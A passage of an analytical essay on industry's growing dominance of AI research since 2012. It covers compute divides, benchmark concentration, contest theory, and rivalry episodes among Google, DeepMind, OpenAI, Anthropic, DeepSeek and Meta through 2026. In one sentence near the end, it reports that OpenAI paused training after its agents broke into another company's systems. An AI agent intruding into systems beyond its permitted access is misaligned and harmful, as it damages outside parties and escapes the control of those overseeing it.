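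Their claim that companies and elite universities "crowded out" the rest needs care, because the calculation takes the growth of each conference as given. For every 100 papers added to a conference, it predicts about 12.6 more from universities ranked 201 to 300. If a conference grew by 1,000 papers, the prediction would be 126 more from these universities, and a shortfall of 14 would still leave them with 112 more than before. These universities fell behind the growth of the field, which is a loss of influence, but the estimates do not show that they published less.

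The shock may also have changed the comparison group. A company that moved researchers from software engineering into AI would publish less at the comparison conferences, and the gap would overstate the effect. Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge this for the later years and reply that companies were reducing their published research anyway. That only partly answers the problem, because companies may have reduced research elsewhere by moving people into AI.

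It is also doubtful that the 2012 contest caused the effect. For large technology companies, the effect was small until 2014 and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. By then AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, the Transformer had appeared, and companies were selling products built on deep learning. The study measures how far AI diverged from the rest of computer science after 2012, whatever the reasons.

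Ahmed and Wahed's explanation is unequal access to compute. To test it, they compared each group's papers with a yearly series for the compute used by the best-known models, based on OpenAI's early estimates. After 2012, companies' papers rose with the series far more than elite universities' papers did. But the series extends the 3.4-month doubling to 2019, which puts that year's value at about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 50 times what GPT-3 used a year later. The series is also the same for every conference, so it cannot separate the effect of compute from that of anything else that rose steeply in the late 2010s.

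The wording of abstracts is more direct evidence. At AAAI, a general AI conference, abstracts from large technology companies between 2012 and 2018 used more terms for deep networks. Those from universities ranked 301 to 500 used more terms for older methods, such as support vector machines, and discussed computing requirements more. A shortage of GPUs would produce this pattern, but so would a shortage of people trained in deep learning.

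### Doctorates, large models and records

In 2023 Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson of MIT published a paper in *Science* that counted more than publications. According to MIT Sloan, Thompson said people might worry that academics "would get priced out", and he said the research showed this was happening.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI doctorates in North America going to industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
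| Papers at leading AI conferences with a company author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Companies' share of the largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Time that companies, alone or with universities, held benchmark records | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

The doctoral figure is the most striking but perhaps the least alarming. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson note that the share of graduates going into industry is still slightly below the average for engineering, so AI had come to resemble other fields whose graduates mostly work in industry. A doctoral graduate at Google may also keep publishing, as the Transformer's inventors did. The benchmark records, which cover 20 tasks from image recognition to robotics, count joint models as industry's, so some of the 91% is partly university work. The jump in industry's share of the largest models is harder to discount.

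Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, reached a similar result with 650 notable models. They called a model large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. University teams built about 65% of these models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s, while company-only teams built about 81% in 2022. Of the 23 new models with more than a billion parameters that year, company-only teams built 16 and university-only teams built one.

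The gap in everyday research was smaller. Besiroglu and colleagues examined the hardware reported in 2,333 NeurIPS papers from 2021 and found that, on average, teams with company authors used machines about five times as powerful as academic teams did. Around 30% of the teams with company authors had better equipment than the best-equipped university team, but many others had about the same equipment as academics. A minority of very expensive company projects therefore raised the average, and universities could still afford to do a good deal of deep learning research in 2021.

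They also studied about 1.2 million publications in the 25 largest topics in machine learning. Between 2012 and 2021, when words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" became 10% more common in a topic's abstracts, the share of its papers written by academics alone fell by about 1.7%. Rising costs may have driven academics out, or companies may have moved into commercially promising topics and brought their computers with them.

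Besiroglu and colleagues point out that academics do not always want more compute, because small improvements to a well-explored method interest companies more than they do universities. Still, there is good evidence of a shortage. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report that academic demand for GPUs on Canada's national research computers rose 25-fold from 2013, and that in recent years the system could meet only a fifth of it.

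By 2025 universities had almost disappeared from the list of notable models. Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's data, attributes 87 of that year's 95 notable models to companies, five to companies and universities jointly, and one to a university. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba together made 42 of the 95. The list consists largely of record-setting or much-cited models, so it favours work that requires a large budget.

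Counts of papers show nearly the opposite. Universities produced 68% of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11%. Among the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, the number from companies fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. Companies were withholding more of their work over the same years, so this fall does not show that they were losing influence. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Publication counts were a fair record of who did the research in 2015, but by the mid-2020s they missed much of the work at the frontier.

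### A few data sets from twelve institutions

Benchmarks can concentrate influence too, because whoever builds a popular data set helps decide which problems are seen as important. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, using Papers With Code, an online catalogue that links machine learning papers to the data sets they use. Their main analysis covers 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as recognising faces or translating text.

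Koch and colleagues measured the concentration of data set use with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use all the data sets for a task equally often and 1 if they use only one. For example, the coefficient is 0.60 if researchers use one data set 64 times and nine others 4 times each. The median across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they estimate that the coefficient rose by about 0.11 between 2015 and 2020. Concentration rose less in language research, and in some versions of the calculation it did not rise there at all.

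Researchers often borrowed these popular data sets from other tasks. In the median computer vision task, about 72% of uses involved data built for another task, compared with 27% in the median language task. Only about 7% of image generation papers used data made for that task. Across all tasks, data sets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses in the sample. In an interview for AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch said that these institutions mostly owe their position to one or two data sets each.

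These figures are the basis for the argument that benchmarks favour large companies. Good data sets can cost millions of dollars, and some need material that few organisations have, such as recordings from self-driving cars. Wealthy institutions therefore build most of them and choose the problems that matter to those institutions. Researchers elsewhere have to use the same data because reviewers recognise it, and then compete for records against teams with more GPUs. Koch and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where companies, the US military or the Chinese government had paid for four of the eight main data sets.

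But shared data sets also help people without money. The institution that builds one pays for the labelling, and everyone else can use it for free, as AlexNet's builders did with ImageNet. So even if a few institutions make most of the data sets, good results on them can come from a wider group.

Concentration also does not prove that researchers were misled. Koch told AIhub that the study measured the risk of distorted progress and did not test whether any distortion occurred. The unchanged rankings on ImageNot suggest that ImageNet's dominance did little harm to the choice between well-known networks, but the weak gains on eye scans and satellite pictures are less reassuring.

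### Did industry's money speed progress or narrow it?

On the optimistic view, companies paid for experiments that no university could afford and gave away much of what they produced. For example, Google released the language model BERT in 2018, which let academics study a model they could not have trained themselves. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. *Who is leading in AI* (2023) reports that papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as others. Citations are weak evidence for this view, however, because a famous employer attracts readers and companies tend to hire people whose work is already well known.

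The pessimistic view, which is part of the monoculture thesis, is that the money drew talent away from other ideas. Koch and Peterson describe the thesis as one in which large technology companies replaced government as the main outside influence on the field. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* finds that young, highly cited scholars at leading universities are the most likely to move to industry, and that their later papers tend to be less novel and have less impact. This decline could also have innocent causes, since people hired after an unusually successful paper usually do less well with the next one wherever they work, and a company may keep their best results secret.

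Both views could be right, since a field can move faster along one path while fewer people explore the others. They differ over what the researchers would have done without the companies' money. The existing counts are weak evidence on this because most of them measure shares, and a method's share can fall even if no one abandons it.

A better count would match each researcher who joined a company with a similar one who stayed at a university, and compare the topics they worked on before and after the move. If most of those who moved were already working on deep learning, industry took little away from the alternatives to deep learning. A yearly count of the people working on each alternative would show whether the number fell or just didn't grow.

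Researchers could test the claim that industry sped progress by tracing the methods used in today's models to where they were invented. They could start with Barnett's list of 36 pre-training innovations, assign each to its inventors' employers, and weight it by the compute it saves in retraining experiments. If companies supplied a much larger share of the compute savings than of the papers, that would support the claim, but it would not show whether the same people would have made the same discoveries at a university with enough GPUs.

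Public computing schemes could help answer that last question. Governments have begun to offer universities time on shared AI computers, including through the US National AI Research Resource, and these schemes usually have more applicants than places. Researchers could compare the later work of groups that narrowly won time with that of groups that narrowly missed it, to see what academics do when compute is no longer the obstacle. If the winners turned to large language models, the shortage had been shaping their choice of subject. If they kept working on other methods, universities' small share of large models would partly reflect what academics prefer to study.

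## Competition between firms and countries: evidence from episodes

Counts of papers and staff show where AI researchers worked, but not why employers paid so much to hire them. Executives often say a rival left them no choice. Bids, emails and release dates provide some checks on this claim, because a few record what a decision-maker knew about a rival at the time.

### What contest theory predicts

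Economists treat a research race as a contest in which several firms spend money and one takes the prize. In a standard version by Gordon Tullock, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If n identical firms compete for a prize worth V, each spends V × (n − 1)/n², for a total of V × (n − 1)/n. For a $90 billion prize, two firms would spend $22.5 billion each, or $45 billion in total, and three would spend $20 billion each, or $60 billion in total. Adding a rival raises total spending, although each firm spends less. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) notes that the classic model of a patent race, in which the first firm to innovate takes the whole reward, is equivalent to this contest if the firms are patient.

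Higher spending brings faster progress only if the firms try different things. Suppose one of twelve ideas works and a lab needs a month to test each. Three labs that divide the ideas finish within four months, using at most 12 lab-months. If they keep their results secret and all test the ideas in the same order, starting with the most promising, the search can take 12 months and 36 lab-months. Firms in a contest have good reason to be secretive, since publishing helps their rivals. So the theory predicts more spending and some gain in speed, but also duplicated work and less sharing. Rivalry should be fiercest between firms that are nearly level. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) cites models of two-stage races in which firms are most willing to increase their effort when they are close together.

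*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies contest theory to today's AI companies. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a research rule that applied to all three, they would take 69 months. These figures illustrate the theory but do not measure the effect of rivalry, because Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario, assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research, and set the strength of the contest so that they would choose that share.

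Gan's formula also implies that rivalry must change behaviour enormously to shift the arrival date much. Halving the research share delays arrival only from 18 to 22 months, because the labs' total compute keeps growing. Delaying it to 69 months would require cutting the share to about 0.06%, close to a halt. The model assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. If rivalry is the reason companies buy so many chips, the model omits what may be rivalry's largest effect on speed.

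### Forty-four million dollars for three people

After AlexNet's win, the Chinese internet company Baidu offered Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever $12 million to join it. Hinton consulted lawyers and decided to auction the three of them as a company, DNNresearch. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 80 people, describes the auction in December 2012. DeepMind, then a small London start-up, dropped out early. Microsoft left when the price passed $30 million, returned at $37 million and left again. Google and Baidu were still raising their bids when Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million because he and his students wanted to work for Google. The University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* announced the sale to Google on 12 March 2013.

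The rival bids nearly quadrupled the price, but the extra $32 million went to three people and did not pay for chips or experiments. Companies were bidding for a skill that very few people had, and in the short run a higher price could not increase the number of people who had it. The auction probably did not change where Hinton went. He had already spent part of 2012 at Google, officially as an intern. Google's research director, Peter Norvig, told MIT Technology Review that the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else’s". Without the auction, the three would probably have joined a company with large computers for less money.

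The price mattered more as a signal. Braun (2014), a machine learning researcher, noted that within about a year Facebook had hired Yann LeCun to run a new research centre and Amazon had opened a lab with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore. The Economist's *Million-Dollar Babies*, written soon after AlphaGo's victory, reports that technology companies had spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals in the previous year.

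Companies shared at least as much research at this stage as before, although the theory predicted a decline. Scientists wanted to publish, so companies competing to hire them allowed it. Apple, which had kept its research secret, told a conference audience in December 2016 that its AI staff would start publishing. Competition for researchers favoured openness for most of the decade, and competition for customers outweighed it only later.

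### DeepMind, OpenAI and the emails

Demis Hassabis had always told DeepMind's staff that the company would stay independent. Metz and colleagues report that he changed his mind after the auction, because he could not match what large companies would pay for researchers. Facebook offered DeepMind's founders more money, but Google accepted their conditions, which included a ban on military use and an independent ethics board. Google bought the company in January 2014 for $650 million. DeepMind then made losses that no start-up of the time could have sustained, including £470 million in 2018 alone. Google covered them and gave DeepMind far more computing power.

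Elon Musk, an early investor, was unhappy with the sale. His later lawsuit against OpenAI put many of the founders' emails on the public record. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk sought more than $130 billion and that the trial opened on 27 April 2026. Each side in a lawsuit publishes the emails that help its case, so these are not a neutral sample. But the founders wrote the emails years before the dispute, which makes them better evidence of motive than anything the founders say now.

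The emails show that fear of Google was a founding motive for OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). OpenAI opened that December as a non-profit. When Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counter-offers to OpenAI's first recruits, he suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk agreed to higher pay in February 2016, writing that otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". In the same email, quoted by Tom's Hardware, he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news".

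In a 2018 email about compute, Musk, who had left OpenAI's board, wrote that the company needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Fortune (2024), citing OpenAI, reports that as a non-profit the company had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, well short of what he thought it needed to keep up with Google.

Microsoft supplied the money, and an email from a different lawsuit shows why. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead. He wrote that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale" and had needed about six months to train a copy of a Google language model because its computers were inadequate. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted a deal with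 OpenAI. Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment the following month. This is the clearest documented case of rivalry raising spending, because the private email came before the decision and named the rival.

It is harder to say what would have happened without OpenAI. Google invented the Transformer and was training language models with 11 billion parameters by 2019, so somebody would surely have built something like GPT-3. But Google's researchers were spread over many projects, while OpenAI's fitted the early scaling laws and then trained a model more than ten times as large as Google's. OpenAI probably made that step happen earlier, perhaps by a year or two. A new competitor also came out of OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 work, disliked the Microsoft deal and left with colleagues, and about 15 of them founded Anthropic in 2021.

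### ChatGPT and two code reds

Rivalry affected when OpenAI released ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had worried that another company might release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, and that staff had prepared ChatGPT in 13 days using an older model. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it, so the worry was reasonable.

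Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The company announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, opened it to the public on 21 March, and merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April. Metz and colleagues report that Google's shares were down 11% three months after ChatGPT's release.

But Google was already building large language models before ChatGPT came out. It presented a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021, and in April 2022 it described PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters that used about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. The scramble after ChatGPT changed when the public got these models and how Google organised its research, but it can hardly have changed the models themselves, which already existed.

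There is no visible jump in the compute records either. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest models grew four- to fivefold a year both before and after 2022. Rivalry may have had little effect on the pace of scaling, or growth might have slowed as training bills passed $100 million if ChatGPT had not kept it going. The second explanation is plausible, but ChatGPT also showed that millions of people would use such a product, and that would have attracted money even without a rival.

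Three years later Google and OpenAI had switched positions. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, Altman declared a code red at OpenAI on 1 December, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's product business, said the model had been in preparation for many months. That must be broadly true, since nobody can train a frontier model in ten days. A code red can move staff between projects and bring forward the release of a model already in training.

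### DeepSeek and the chips it could not buy

Governments competed too. In issue 52 of the newsletter *Import AI*, Clark called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment" and said it helped provoke the country's national AI strategy of July 2017, which aimed for world leadership by 2030. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections to other chips, and a year later the United States barred that as well.

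DeepSeek, a lab set up by a Chinese hedge fund, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its technical report of December 2024 gives a total of 2.8 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. To cope with the slow links between chips, the engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for passing data between machines. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in the summer of 2024 that the problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

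The export controls therefore changed only some of DeepSeek's methods. Mixture-of-experts models are older than the controls, and any lab with a small budget would look for cheap ways to train. But with better chips, DeepSeek would not have needed its workarounds for slow links. Liang's complaint suggests that DeepSeek would have preferred to train a larger model, and national rivalry slowed the company at least as much as it stimulated it.

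The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that his company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but it had said in December that the model would be ready around the end of January. Rivalry had more effect on what OpenAI shared than on when it released o3-mini. In February the company began showing users more of its models' reasoning, and in August it released language models with downloadable weights, its first since GPT-2.

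### Staff and chips since 2025

Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. After several researchers left for Meta, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, wrote to staff that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something", according to Neuron Makers, an anonymous history published online.

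Google had set a precedent in August 2024, when it paid $2.7 billion to license the technology of the start-up Character.AI and rehire Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors. That was about 60 times what it had paid for DNNresearch, although the later deal also covered other staff and bought out investors.

As in 2012, most of this money moved researchers from one lab to another. This helps the field if they do better work with more computing power at the new lab, but hurts it if the move breaks up a productive team. Nobody has measured the net effect. The moves probably do spread methods, since researchers take what they know with them even if their old employer is secretive.

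When packaging plants are full, bidding between companies mainly affects who gets the chips, not how many are made. But high prices also pay for new plants, and TSMC plans to double its packaging capacity between 2026 and 2027 in response to them. Competition can therefore increase the total supply of compute after a year or more, but it cannot do the same for experienced researchers.

### Leaders publish less, and followers catch up anyway

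OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the sources of its training text and the compute it needed. Its GPT-4 report of March 2023 gave none of these, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Sutskever told The Verge that "it's competitive out there", and that the company had been wrong to share so much in the past.

Google also restricted publication at about the same time. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, then head of its AI research, had told staff in February to hold back papers until Google had turned the work into products. In April 2025 DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that papers on generative AI could wait six months for release. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025,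 though the criteria and the list of companies also changed. Yet *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation* (Jacobs, 2025) recounts that Dean answered "No" when Hinton asked whether Google regretted publishing the Transformer paper.

Secrecy also hampers safety checks. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the promise has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

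Chinese companies have mostly shared their work instead. DeepSeek published R1's training method and let anyone download its weights, and Alibaba and Moonshot have also released strong models, though the training data usually stay private. Liang said in 2024 that "moats created by closed source are temporary". A follower has less to lose by sharing than a leader does, and it gains users, outside improvements and a reputation. Meta released its Llama models while it was behind OpenAI, so the pattern is not limited to China. Contest theory explains this well if secrecy protects a lead.

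Secrecy has not protected leads for long. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was the first model to beat GPT-4 on most of the usual tests, in March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release. DeepSeek's R1 came four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, although OpenAI had described its method only in general terms. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Amodei gave a similar estimate in November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He thinks leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

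Rivals catch up quickly partly because they learn from a leader's success. In one of the models that *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* reviews, a firm's early success always helps its opponent, because it shows that the problem is easier than people feared. After o1, every lab knew that reinforcement learning could produce long chains of reasoning, and could stop spending on alternatives. Followers can also use distillation, which means training on the leader's answers. Willison (2026) quotes Amodei's call for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations".

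These gaps are measured between release dates, but a company may have a much better model in private. OpenAI had GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) accounts for this lag in its model of the race by assuming that rivals can observe a firm's internal progress only after a delay. The true lead could therefore be longer than the release dates suggest, or shorter if the follower also has an unreleased model.

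### What insiders said in 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In an early count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. The signatories included several chief scientists.

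The statements became stronger in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as calling it "absurd" to race at all costs. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field", an unusual admission from the head of a leading company.

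Amodei's November proposal has five parts, including outside testing and evaluators inside companies. It also includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He rejects a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, which he called "very substantial". If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve tenfold, as Ho guesses, effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, or about 1.6-fold in six weeks and 2.7-fold in three months. On a log scale, a six-week delay would therefore use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

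David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that Anthropic and OpenAI are a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down whenever they like. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints his argument. He suspects them of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they regulate. Karpf (2026), writing from a different political direction in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Limiting every company's pace would tend to preserve the current ranking, and rich companies can more easily follow rules that require large legal departments. The New York legislator Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of lobbying against the sort of audits its staff say they want.

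These objections are good reasons to distrust the proposed remedies, but they do not show that the pressure is imaginary. Coxon gave up a job, and Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement although a freeze would leave Meta behind. Sacks's point is a better challenge to the claim that nobody can slow down alone. Anthropic delayed a training run for six weeks, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into another company's systems. Neither company fell out of the lead, so short delays are evidently manageable, though longer ones could still be ruinous.

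Two firms could agree to slow down, as Sacks suggests, but that might be illegal. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust law may deter even useful cooperation on safety. An agreement between two firms would also not be enough if Google or a Chinese lab carried on. Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's September essay, and Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won’t pause". In Gan's model, when one lab slows down, its rivals slow down by less. The safety accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September does not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

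The 2026 statements are limited evidence about progress since 2012. They show that people in the leading companies believe they would go more slowly if their rivals did, but not how much more slowly. They also concern a period when the leaders were a few months apart and selling very profitable products, which was not the situation in 2015.

### Predictable gains attract rivals

Rapid progress may also increase rivalry. If companies can forecast what a larger model will do, the expected prize grows, and more of them enter the contest. Under Tullock's formula, two firms together spend half the prize, and any number of firms spend at most the whole prize, so adding rivals to a two-firm contest can at most double spending. The cost of the largest training runs has risen from the price of two gaming cards to hundreds of millions of dollars, so in this model nearly all of the increase must come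 from a larger prize. Real firms do not all value the prize equally, as the model assumes, but this could not account for the difference between a factor of two and a factor of several hundred thousand.

The order of events fits this explanation in several cases. Training compute began growing fast before any auction for researchers. Companies joined after the gains had become visible. Anthropic was founded after GPT-3 had shown what scale could do, and xAI and the French company Mistral followed in 2023, after ChatGPT. Scott's 2019 email fits both explanations, because he was worried about a rival's lead in scale.

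Self-driving cars are a rough comparison. From about 2015, carmakers and technology companies competed intensely to build them, with billions of dollars and many of the same kinds of engineers, but progress was much slower than they had promised. No one had a method that turned a larger budget into predictable improvement, and many investors gave up. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had funded, closed in 2022.
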